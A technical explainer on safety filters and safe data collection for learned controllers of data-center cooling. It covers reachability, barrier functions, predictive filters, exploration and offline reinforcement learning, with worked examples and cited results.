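A safety filter checks each action a learned policy proposes before the action reaches the plant, whereas robust model predictive control replaces the policy with an optimizer. If the plant can still stay within its limits after the action, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes a safe action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter as three parts: a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the plant safe, and a rule for changing actions that fail the test.

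### Why a range check is not enough

Many controllers already clip their actions, which means moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of the range. Unlike this fixed range, the set of actions that a safety filter permits depends on the state of the plant.

A small example shows why this matters. A cold aisle would warm by 0.75 °C every five minutes without cooling. Let $u$ be the cooling during one such step, also in °C, so that

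$$x^+=x+0.75-u$$

The cooling level ranges from 0 to 1 but can change by at most 0.25 per step, because fans and valves need time to respond. The aisle is at 26.4 °C, its limit is 27 °C, and the last cooling level was 0.5. To save energy, the policy proposes lowering it to 0.25.

That value is inside the range and respects the rate limit, so clipping does not change it. It also passes a check of the next temperature, because the aisle would reach only 26.9 °C. But one step later, the cooling can be at most 0.5, and the aisle reaches 27.15 °C whatever the controller does. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out this weakness in the "safety layers" of some reinforcement learning systems, which project an unsafe action onto the closest safe one but consider only the next step.

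A fixed range could prevent the violation only by requiring cooling of at least 0.75 at all times. The aisle could then never warm up, even from 20 °C, and the policy could save almost nothing.

A safety filter looks for an action that leaves a safe continuation. Suppose the controller applies $u$ now and then raises the cooling by 0.25 at every step. The next three temperatures are

$$27.15-u,\qquad 27.65-2u,\qquad 27.90-3u$$

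By the third step the cooling matches the heat gain, so the temperature stops rising. All three values stay at or below 27 °C if $u$ is at least 0.325, a minimum set by the second value. The filter therefore returns 0.325, the smallest change to the proposed 0.25 that still allows the temperature to be kept within the limit. The aisle warms to 26.825 °C, then to exactly 27 °C with cooling of 0.575, and cooling of 0.75 holds it there.

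In this example a few lines of arithmetic find the safe actions. For larger plants, engineers use one of three general constructions.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis calculates the best that any controller could do from each state. Let $l(x)$ be the margin to the limit, here 27 minus the temperature. The value function is

$$V(x)=\sup_{\mathbf{u}}\ \min_{\tau\ge 0}\ l(x(\tau))$$

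The formula computes the smallest margin that ever occurs under each possible future control sequence $\mathbf{u}$, and $V(x)$ is the largest of these. Some sequence keeps the plant safe forever if and only if $V(x)\ge 0$, so the states with $V\ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set.

With discrete steps, software can start from $V=l$ and repeat

$$V(x)\leftarrow\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

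until the values stop changing. To cover disturbances, it also takes the minimum over every disturbance in the uncertainty set, as if an opponent chose the worst one.

In the example, the state must include the last cooling level because it restricts the next one. The current state has a value of 0.6, since the controller can raise the cooling to 0.75 and hold the aisle at 26.4 °C. The state after the proposed action has a value of −0.15, the overshoot that no later action can prevent.

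The simplest filter of this kind applies the policy's action if the next value is non-negative, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest next value, which here is 0.75. That is far more cooling than the plant needs for safety. A filter can also use $V$ to find the safe action closest to the policy's, which here is 0.325.

Looking up a value takes almost no time during operation, but calculating the table beforehand can be impossible. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the example's two variables and a trillion for six. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller used 50 measurements. Wang and colleagues recommend the grid method for plants with few state variables and known equations.

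### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $b$ describes one safe set, which need not be the largest. It is non-negative inside the set, and the filter solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(f(x,u))-b(x)\ge-\alpha(b(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(r)\le r$. If $\alpha(r)=0.5r$, the plant may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step. The margin can shrink but never becomes negative, so the plant stays in the set.

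The proof requires that some permitted action meets the condition in every state of the set. The obvious choice, $b=27-x$, fails this test. At 26.9 °C with cooling of 0.25 it equals 0.1, yet no permitted action keeps it from turning negative. A valid barrier has to reserve some margin for cooling that is not yet running, for example

$$b(x,p)=27-x-2\max\{0,\,0.75-p\}$$

where $p$ is the last cooling level. Whenever this $b$ is non-negative, the controller can keep it from falling by raising the cooling by 0.25, or to 0.75 if that is a smaller increase.

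With $\alpha(r)=r$ the filter returns 0.55, and with $\alpha(r)=0.5r$ it returns about 0.57. Both are well above 0.325, because this barrier describes a smaller set than the largest safe one. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions generally have this drawback.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimization problem with a single safety condition. In continuous time, if the action enters the equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Finding $b$ is the hard part, because there is no general method for nonlinear plants, and limits on the actions, like the rate limit here, make the search harder.

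### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid calculating a large safe set in advance. Their filter plans a way back to a small one at every step. In its simplest form, with an exact model, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal{X},\quad u_i\in\mathcal{U},\quad x_N\in\mathcal{S}_f$$

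The safety filter has the same constraints as model predictive control, but its objective measures only how far the first action is from the policy's proposal and includes no energy cost. The terminal set $\mathcal{S}_f$ contains states from which a known backup controller keeps the plant safe.

For the aisle, $\mathcal{S}_f$ can consist of all states with a temperature of at most 27 °C and cooling of at least 0.5, because from there the backup controller can reach 0.75 in one step and hold the temperature. A one-step plan must end with cooling of at least 0.5, so the filter returns 0.5. A two-step plan can raise the cooling to that level in its second step, so the filter returns 0.325. Longer plans can thus make up for a small terminal set.

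If the filter fails to find a new plan at some later step, it follows the rest of its last plan and then hands over to the backup controller, as the controller of Koller and colleagues does. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved in an earlier paper, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), that this keeps a linear plant with bounded disturbances safe. The stored plan, corrected at each step for the measured deviation, does not violate the limits under any disturbance within the bound, and it ends in $\mathcal{S}_f$, where the backup controller is known to be safe.

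This proof does not depend on the policy, which appears only in the objective, so the policy can be a neural network, even a badly trained one, or a human operator.

The terminal set can be any region in which a known controller is safe. In a server hall, this might be the region around normal operation under the old PID control, if engineers have established that it is safe.

For nonlinear plants, Wabersich and Zeilinger use data to estimate a probability distribution for the model's unknown parameters. The plan must stay where the model's uncertainty is low, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen probability for the whole run. They tested this version in simulation on a pendulum and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

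The filter needs little preparation but must solve a planning problem at every step. For linear plants with linear limits, this is again a quadratic program, while for nonlinear plants the solver may be slow or find no solution. Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation. It simulates one fixed backup policy from the state that the proposed action would lead to, and applies the backup action immediately if that simulation breaks a limit. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares shielding with two related designs by the set of states in which each does not change the policy's action.

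### Adding a disturbance bound

So far in the example, the aisle has followed its equation exactly. Suppose instead that load and weather can cause up to 0.05 °C of error in each step. The filter then tightens the limit on the planned temperature, as robust MPC does, to 26.95 °C after one step and 26.90 °C after two. The smallest safe cooling rises from 0.325 to 0.375.

Increasing the bound raises this minimum by the same amount, up to a bound of 0.25 °C. Above that, the worst-case heat gain exceeds the full cooling capacity of 1, so no filter can give a robust guarantee.

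| Method | Cooling returned | Next temperature | Computation at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping or one-step check | 0.25 | 26.9 °C, then at least 27.15 °C | almost none |
| Reachability, switching | 0.75 | 26.4 °C | table lookup |
| Barrier function, $\alpha(r)=r$ | 0.55 | 26.6 °C | one-step optimization |
| Predictive filter, one-step plan | 0.5 | 26.65 °C | planning problem |
| Predictive filter, two-step plan | 0.325 | 26.825 °C | planning problem |
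| Predictive filter, two-step plan, error up to 0.05 °C | 0.375 | 26.775 °C, ±0.05 °C | planning problem |

### What a filter depends on

Every safety filter needs a model of the plant, a bound on the model's error, a backup controller and an estimate of the plant's current state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the estimate has to be up to date and that the filter needs a fallback for when its optimization fails.

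An error in any of these affects the plant. If the aisle's sensor reads 0.1 °C too low, the filter that returned 0.325 can hold the reading at 27.0 °C while the air is at 27.1 °C. The temperature peaks at about 27.2 °C if the servers heat the aisle by 0.85 °C per step instead of 0.75 °C, or if an aging valve lets the cooling rise by only 0.15 per step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that a filter is generally easier to find than a good policy, because it only has to keep the plant safe, not run it well. They say this in reply to the objection that a filter merely moves the safety problem from the policy to these four parts. The parts are also easier to verify than a policy. Engineers can command full cooling and time how fast it arrives, or compare a sensor with a calibrated one, but they cannot test a neural network on every combination of 50 measurements. Because the proof does not involve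 the policy, they can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again.

The reply is convincing for the backup controller and the sensors, but weaker for the model and its error bound. The heat gain depends on server load, which depends on other people's software, and the model must be accurate near the limit, where logs contain the fewest measurements.

A safety filter can increase violations when its conditions fail. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart balancing a pole, with a controller that proposed noisy commands. When the cart only had to hold its position, an ordinary predictive filter cut violations from 79% of steps to zero. When it had to follow a moving reference with the same noise, the cart broke its limits in 68% of steps with the filter and 23% without it. With more noise, the filter's solver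 found no solution.

A valid predictive filter is safe for every proposal, however noisy, so at least one condition of the proof must have failed. Yin and colleagues blame the filter's short planning horizon. Model error is another likely cause, since the filter used linear equations for a nonlinear cart. Yin and colleagues also tested the same kind of filter on a linear model of four connected water tanks, which resembles a cooling plant much more than a cart does. The filter prevented every violation there, even in a test where unfiltered control broke the limits in 94% of steps.

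The reply therefore mostly holds for a slow plant with well-understood physics and a simple way to add cooling. It is much weaker when the filter contains learned parts, because someone has to verify those too.

### Filters with learned parts

Several filters from 2026 learn the model, the safety test or both. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a predictive filter called UPSi on an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the plant's random noise. For a single state variable, the filter's measure of certainty is

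$$G=\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2+\sigma_{\text{disagreement}}^2}$$

$G$ is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise. The filter surrounds its planned path with sets that should contain every possible outcome. These sets must stay within the safety limits and within the region where $G$ exceeds a threshold, so the filter cannot choose a plan that relies on the model's predictions where there was no training data.

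In a cart-pole simulation, the predicted sets contained all 100,000 paths. But Frauenknecht and colleagues gave the filter the correct noise limit and smoothness constants, which an operator would rarely know. The theorem also assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible error wherever $G$ is high. Singh's robot ensemble, whose members agreed closely on wrong predictions, shows how this assumption can fail.

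The researchers simplified the filter for the training tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone. It ignored linearization errors and had no feedback along the plan, which they state breaks the formal guarantee. The simplified filter still allowed substantially fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter, and the policies performed about as well as they did without a filter. The solver was too slow for real-time use, so they did not test the filter on hardware.

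Yin and colleagues learn the filter without a model. They keep the quadratic program of a predictive filter but use reinforcement learning to set the parameters in its constraints, rewarding the filter for staying safe and for leaving harmless actions unchanged. The filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, for example 10, instead of the full optimization. On the cart-pole, it took about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the ordinary predictive filter.

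With the learned filter, the cart stayed within its limits in every reported test. At the highest noise level, the unfiltered cart broke its limits in 85% of steps while holding its position and in 97% while following a reference. With an ordinary neural network trained as a filter, it still broke them in 9.6% and 0.7% of steps, respectively.

The structure of the quadratic program also makes a safety certificate possible. A second optimization searches all safe states and proposals for the combination that would take the filtered plant furthest outside the safe set. If no combination takes it outside, the filter is safe for every proposal. This calculation, however, needs an exact linear model of the plant, so the method is model-free only during training. It also assumes that the solver converges, which a cutoff at 10 iterations does not ensure. Yin and colleagues measured violations and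 computing load in their experiments and left uncertain plants to future work.

Huriot and colleagues combine a learned reachability value function with adaptive conformal inference. Their filter uses camera images to predict how safe the policy's action is, then subtracts a margin based on how much its previous predictions overestimated safety. If the result is too low, a learned backup policy takes over. After too many bad predictions, the margin becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over regardless of the prediction.

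They compared this with a fixed threshold in a simulation where a car had to reach goals among obstacles. Each run had 1,000 steps, and the target error rate was 10%:

| Controller | Unsafe steps per run | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 287 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive threshold | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold removed most of the unsafe steps that the fixed one allowed, while using the backup policy only slightly more. With either filter, the car reached less than half as many goals as it did without one. The count of unsafe steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on the same learned value function as the filter, counting a step as unsafe when the function is negative. The table would therefore miss any dangerous state that the function wrongly marks as safe. The method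 also does not certify the backup policy.

None of these three filters yet offers a robust guarantee that a server hall could use. An ordinary predictive filter with a physical model and a conservative error bound is less sophisticated, but reviewers can check it.

### Policies trained without their filter

A policy trained without its filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. In the aisle example, suppose the policy lowers the cooling towards 0.25 whenever the rate limit allows. With the switching filter, the cooling settles into a cycle of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75 that repeats every 20 minutes. This oscillation, called chattering, wears out equipment and can waste energy. If cooling were proportional to fan speed, and fan power to the cube of fan speed, the cycle would use about 17% more fan energy than steady cooling at 0.75, which removes the same amount of heat.

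A filter that makes the smallest possible change avoids the oscillation. It brings the aisle to exactly 27 °C with cooling of 0.75 and then corrects the policy at every step, so the filter, which was meant as a safeguard, becomes the controller. The plant stays at its limit, where any error outside the filter's bound immediately causes a violation.

A filter can also keep a plant safe while preventing it from doing its job. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car whose policy proposed routes to four parking spaces. A wall blocked the route that the policy initially preferred. With a standard filter that followed the preferred route, the car had no collisions in 50 runs, but it stopped near the wall and never parked. With a filter that considered all four routes at once and used a 20-step plan, the car parked in all 50 runs without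 collisions. This filter took about 0.08 seconds per step. It has no terminal set, so it does not guarantee that a safe plan will exist later.

The usual remedy for chattering is to train the policy with the filter in place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues apply the filter to every training action, start each training run from a state that the filter can keep safe, and subtract a penalty for corrections from the reward:

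$$r-\lambda\,\|u_{\text{policy}}-u_{\text{filter}}\|^2$$

In tests on a small real drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly when flown with the filter. The policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and closer to the path. The filter also prevented all violations during that policy's training.

Unlike a penalty for violations, the correction penalty provides a training signal even when the data contain no violations, because the filter corrects an action before the limit is broken. For a policy trained from server-hall logs, engineers could calculate these corrections from the recorded states without running experiments on the plant.

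*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a safety filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward. Its filter is learned and only approximates the ideal one, so the paper's safety result does not apply to the deployed controller.

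Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. They do not consider this a problem as long as the filter is always active. But if a technician in a server hall bypassed the filter during maintenance, the hall would be running on a policy that was never trained to keep the aisle below 27 °C by itself.

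## Learning on a running plant without breaching its limits

Robust planning and safety filters both rely on a bound on the model's error, and engineers can tighten that bound only with data in which the controls varied. On a running plant, they have to collect this data while keeping the plant within its limits. Small changes around familiar settings are the safest, but they reveal the least about how the controls affect the plant.

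### How much variation a model needs

The inputs must keep varying in enough independent ways for the data to separate their effects, a requirement engineers call persistence of excitation. If the fans in a server hall always speed up when the water valves open, the controller can learn only their combined effect. Choosing each setting independently at random satisfies the requirement.

The size of the variation matters too. Suppose engineers want to learn how fan speed affects the temperature of a cold aisle, while unrelated fluctuations with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.2$ °C disturb the readings. If they vary the fan speed at random with a standard deviation of $s$ percentage points, the standard error of the estimated effect after $n$ measurements is about

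$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Reaching a precision of 0.01 °C per percentage point with $s=1$ requires 400 measurements, or 33 hours at five-minute intervals. With $s=5$, it requires 16 measurements, or 80 minutes. But if each percentage point of fan speed changes the temperature by 0.1 °C, the larger variation typically changes the aisle temperature by 0.5 °C instead of 0.1 °C, so the aisle needs a larger margin below the temperature limit.

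*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves safety for a filter that adjusts its model during operation, whether or not the data are informative. With informative data, the parameter estimates also converge, and the plant behaves almost as it would under a controller with an exact model. Without enough excitation to produce such data, the controller has to keep its original safety margin, which reduces performance.

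### What control logs leave out

Most plants already have years of logs, but a controller that reacts to the plant hides the effects of its own actions. Let $x$ be a cold aisle's deviation from its setpoint and $u$ the extra cooling, and suppose that the true plant follows $x^+=0.9x-0.5u$. A proportional controller sets $u=0.8x$, so every entry in the log satisfies $x^+=0.5x$, apart from noise. Two false models fit the log equally well:

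$$x^+=0.5x+0\cdot u\qquad\text{and}\qquad x^+=0.1x+0.5u$$

In the first false model, cooling has no effect, and in the second it heats the aisle. An optimizer using either would cut the cooling to save energy. Ten more years of logs would not expose the error, but adding a small random signal $v$ to the controller's commands would, because the real aisle's temperature changes by $-0.5v$, which neither model predicts.

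Real logs are somewhat more informative than this because setpoints change and operators sometimes intervene. Knowing the controller's formula can also help. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example and concludes that what engineers can identify under feedback depends on their prior knowledge of the plant and controller, and on which inputs they can excite.

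On Google's server floor, PID controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the water entering it. Lazic and colleagues point out that a model trained on logs of this operation may learn only the offset, rather than how the fans and valves affect the air temperature.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a hotel cooling project. Its simulator predicted the effect of a valve setting by looking up similar situations in the building's logs. For some units, it predicted that opening the valve would heat the room, because open valves and hot rooms were correlated in the logs. For most units, it predicted that the valve would have no effect. Valve opening and energy use rose together in the raw data, but in the simulator they moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units.

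Good predictions do not rule out this error. *A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control* (2020) fitted a model of a large building to logs recorded under feedback control, because the researchers could not send test signals to the real system. Its median error was 0.6 °C for room temperatures up to three months ahead. However, these forecasts were made under the old controller, so they do not test how the building would respond to a new controller's actions. The building's operators did not allow a live trial.

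### A growing ball of permitted actions

Lu and colleagues developed a method for safely gathering informative data, with Google's data-center cooling in mind. It starts from a single action known to be safe, such as high fan speed and water flow, and allows larger deviations from that action as the model improves. Safe Bayesian optimization also starts from a known safe setting, but it tunes a controller, whereas this method learns a model of the plant.

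The model is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Least squares chooses the matrices $\hat\theta=(\hat A,\hat B)$ that minimize the squared prediction errors. If the data are persistently exciting, the distance between this estimate and the true $\theta^*$ satisfies, for large $n$,

$$\Pr\left(\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_F<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d\,F^{-1}(1-\alpha/d)}{n\,\lambda_{\min}(Q)}}\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

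The norm on the left is the square root of the sum of squared errors in all matrix entries. On the right, $d$ is the number of state variables and $F^{-1}$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each state variable and action. $Q$ is the average of the products of recorded states and actions, and its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(Q)$ measures the signal in the direction where it is weakest. If some combination of fan and valve settings never varies, $\lambda_{\min}(Q)$ can be zero, which makes the bound infinite. Quadrupling either the amount of data or $\lambda_{\min}(Q)$ halves the bound.

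Call the bound $\varepsilon$. Every model within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate might be the true one, so an action has to be safe under the worst of them. For one step the answer is a formula. The highest expected value of state variable $\ell$ is

$$\hat A_\ell x_0+\hat B_\ell u+\varepsilon\,\|(x_0,u)\|$$

where $\hat A_\ell$ and $\hat B_\ell$ are the rows for that variable. The first two terms are the ordinary prediction, and the third is the margin for model error. Over many steps the errors in $A$ compound, and the formulas that Lu and colleagues derived were too cautious to be useful. They use a numerical search instead:

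1. Choose a radius $\delta$ around the known safe action. The controller may take any sequence of actions inside this ball.
2. Search for the model within $\varepsilon$ and the actions within $\delta$ that together push the temperature highest during the run.
3. If the temperature stays below its limit, double $\delta$ and search again. Once a search finds a violation, narrow down the largest radius that passes.
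4. Explore with random actions inside the ball, update the model with the new data, and return to the first step.

Lu and colleagues tested this on a simulated air-handling unit, using a modified model from a Google data center with five state variables and two controls. Each run lasted 20 steps of 30 seconds. They first gave the algorithm the correct model and varied the error it had to allow for. At a relative error of 2.15%, the ball had a radius of about 0.24 in normalized units, while the two settings in the safe action were each roughly 1.8. Above 2.15%, no ball passed the test, leaving only the safe action.

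In a second experiment the algorithm had to learn the model. It explored either inside one growing ball or inside up to 14 balls, with new ones centered on the edges of old ones. The error bounds had 95% confidence. After 20,000 measurements the results were:

| Exploration | Error bound $\varepsilon$ | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

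The extra balls helped because they let the settings vary more widely. By the formula, a single ball would need about 37,000 measurements to reach the same bound, if its data stayed equally informative. In both cases the bound was four to five times the actual error, so the method was much more conservative than necessary.

Collecting 20,000 measurements takes 166 hours on one unit, not counting the time for the plant to settle between runs. Lu and colleagues expect a real data center to need far less time, because many units can explore at once and the model need not be accurate in regions a good controller would never visit.

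No proof covers the start of the process, so safety in this phase has to depend on expert knowledge. Repeating the safe action gives too little variation to compute a bound, and the algorithm therefore needs as input a small initial ball already known to be safe. If the single-ball bound shrank with the square root of the number of measurements, it was around 5% after the first 2,000, which would be too loose to permit any exploration under the first experiment's temperature limit.

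The later guarantee is also weaker than the worst-case search suggests. Both experiments tested safety only in expectation, which leaves out the noise. The search can stop at a local maximum and miss the true worst case, and the resulting ball would then be too large. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. Ten updates brought the total to 20,000 measurements, and the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten guarantees hold together.

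Lu and colleagues warn that risk compounds over repeated runs. This applies to their own method, since collecting 20,000 measurements takes 1,000 runs. If each run had a 1% chance of breaching a limit, about ten would do so. They add that real noise is usually small and bounded, so the compounding partly results from assuming Gaussian noise.

Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, address the repeated updates by giving each one a smaller share of a fixed risk budget than the last. Allowances of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, for example, never total more than 1%. Their controller also does useful work while it learns, because it minimizes a control cost minus a reward for informative inputs. That reward alone does not ensure enough excitation, so they add small random perturbations to the inputs and tighten the limits to make room for them. They prove that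 the model's uncertainty then shrinks to zero however small the perturbations are. This may take a long time, because perturbations a tenth as large need about 100 times as much data.

Liu and Khosravi do not require informative data at the start, but they need a prior distribution that describes the plant correctly. They also assume that the plant is stable and that zero input produces zero output, which lies well inside the limits. In a server hall, zero input would have to mean "no change from a setting known to be safe", so their method would depend on a known safe action, as Lu and colleagues' does.

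Other successors relax the requirement to restart each run from the same state. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) learns the probability that the plant will return to its starting conditions, and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) explores without resets. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a known linear model and picks the most informative action that its safety conditions allow. Like Liu and Khosravi's work, it has been tested only in simulation.

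### Three hours on a live server floor

Google's field experiment used a much simpler method. Lazic and colleagues began with a model that predicted no change at all and let the fans and valves of a large, working server floor wander at random. Every 30 seconds each control moved according to

$$u[t+1]=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u[t]+v)\big),\qquad v\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ limits the change per step to protect the hardware, and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ bound the range the team considered safe. Three hours of operation under these limits were enough to fit the linear model, partly because the hall's regular layout let the team assume that each sensor's reading depends only on nearby units and that similar locations share the same parameters.

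They then compared three models by letting each one run the hall for about a day. The first came from the three hours of exploration and the second from a week of PID logs. The third came from three hours under a controller that always chose the best action according to its latest model, with no deliberate exploration. The table shows the average cost of fan power and water use, in arbitrary units, at times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

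| Arriving water | Server load | Exploration, 3 hours | PID logs, 1 week | No deliberate exploration, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| above 20.5 °C | up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| any | any | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The controller without deliberate exploration cost 27% more overall than the one with it, from the same amount of data. A controller that always does what looks best never tests the alternatives, so it can keep a wrong model indefinitely. The arriving water was warmer during the test without exploration, as a reviewer of the paper pointed out, but this does not explain the gap, because that controller also cost 18 to 31% more within each row of the table.

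The evidence against learning from logs is weaker. The log-based controller cost 7% more in the table, but only 0.6% more when Lazic and colleagues averaged over all times, including those when the hall was off target. The table is the fairer comparison because a controller can save energy by missing its targets. But each controller was tested for only one day, which is short for judging a 7% difference.

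In a separate comparison with the same air-temperature target, the exploration-based controller's cost was 18% lower overall than that of the PID controllers, although PID's cost was lower when the water was cool and the load was light. The exploration-based controller saved 6% in money, and about 9% when it regulated the cold aisles directly.

These results show that a few hours of random exploration can produce a good controller for a real hall, but not that the exploration was safe in the worst case. The safe range came from historical data, not a proof, and like any control log, those data show that an action was safe only in the conditions in which the controller took it. For example, a PID controller runs a fan at low speed when the air is cool enough, but the random walk can set the same speed when the aisle is warm.

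Having several cooling units gives some practical protection. In Lazic and colleagues' model, a cold-aisle temperature depends on at most the six closest air-handling units. If each fan is independently equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance that all six are in the lowest quarter at once is about 1 in 4,000. An operator might accept that risk for three hours, but a robust guarantee would have to cover that case.

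No hard temperature limit applied in either phase, because the exploration formula did not include temperature and the planner treated it only as a target. The planner used the median reading from each local group of sensors, which protects against a failed sensor but can hide a single hot rack. Another reviewer asked whether the team was also monitoring temperatures at critical points.

A predictive safety filter would have been a natural addition, since its safety proof holds for any proposed action, including a random one. It would need an error bound before the first experiment, which would have to come from engineering estimates. A cautious bound would restrict the random walk at first but could be relaxed as data arrived.

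### When safe experiments teach too little

A server hall suits this kind of learning because an aisle warmed by one experiment can cool before the next. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, analyzes the case where the safety margin does not recover. In one example, a device is either healthy or worn, and harder use earns more. On a worn device, each command $u$ permanently uses up $\theta u^2$ of a thermal margin $d_0$. The only evidence of wear is a sensor reading of $\theta u$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

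Until the controller has ruled out wear, it has to keep the sum of all its squared commands below $d_0/\theta$. This also caps what it can learn. The information that distinguishes the two cases is at most

$$\frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2}$$

however long the controller waits. To treat the device as healthy over $T$ steps, with an error probability of $1/T^2$, it needs about $2\ln T$. With $\theta=1$, $d_0=4$ and $\sigma=1$, it can collect 2 units of information, but it needs about 14 for a run of 1,000 steps. A safe controller therefore has to keep treating a healthy device as possibly worn, and what it loses by doing so grows in proportion to time.

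Saligrama also proves that a controller can catch up when experiments are safe, informative and repeatable. Slowing the fans for a few minutes on an ordinary day meets these requirements, but doing so during a chiller failure does not, so knowledge of such failures has to come from a source other than live experiments.

### Training in a simulator

A simulator can repeatedly test settings that would overheat a real hall. Meta starts its simulations from historical observations, tries many airflow settings in a physics-based model of the building, and trains the policy on the ones with the best results. The model's equations specify how airflow removes heat, so Meta does not have to infer a fan's effect from logs.

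However, errors in the simulator lead to errors in the policy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Its developers had calibrated the simulator on measurements from the plant. Over two days, the simulated totals differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Calibration had put several parameters at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements.

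The policy ran stably on the real network but performed significantly worse than in simulation. If the buffer storage temperature left its permitted range, the factory's automation system switched back to the old rules. That fallback matters for safety because a 5% error in energy use over two days is a poor guide to the error in the worst five minutes.

Simulators also become outdated. Lademann and colleagues note that equipment degrades and operators add components, and each change may require recalibration and retraining. Moving from a simulator to a real building is also still uncommon. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), an earlier review by Wang and Hong found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for building control had reached a real building.

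### Learning from logs alone

Offline reinforcement learning needs neither a simulator nor experiments on the plant. It can also use data from every season, whereas Google's three hours of exploration covered one set of conditions. Weather and server load vary without experiments, so logs can provide good data on their effects, but they provide little on actions that the old controller never took.

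The danger lies in how the algorithm updates its value function. A common version moves the estimate for each recorded action towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the next state. The maximum covers all possible actions, including those that the log never contains in that state. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, an overrated action wins the maximum, and its error then spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

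A learner that controls the plant would try the overrated action, see a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline learner never gets that result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated this effect on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm at the same time on identical data, but only one copy chose the robot's actions. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, an offline learner trained on a million steps of expert behavior soon preferred actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task.

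The actions with the highest estimated value tend to be extreme. In the tests in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), they were almost always at the edge of the allowed range, while recorded actions averaged about 60 to 80% of the largest possible size. For a cooling fan, one edge is minimum speed, which a reward for saving energy already favors.

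Small mistakes also accumulate, because each one can take the plant further from the recorded states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with the simpler task of imitating an expert. The bound on the total error grows at best with the square of the number of steps if the learner cannot collect new data, but only linearly if it can.

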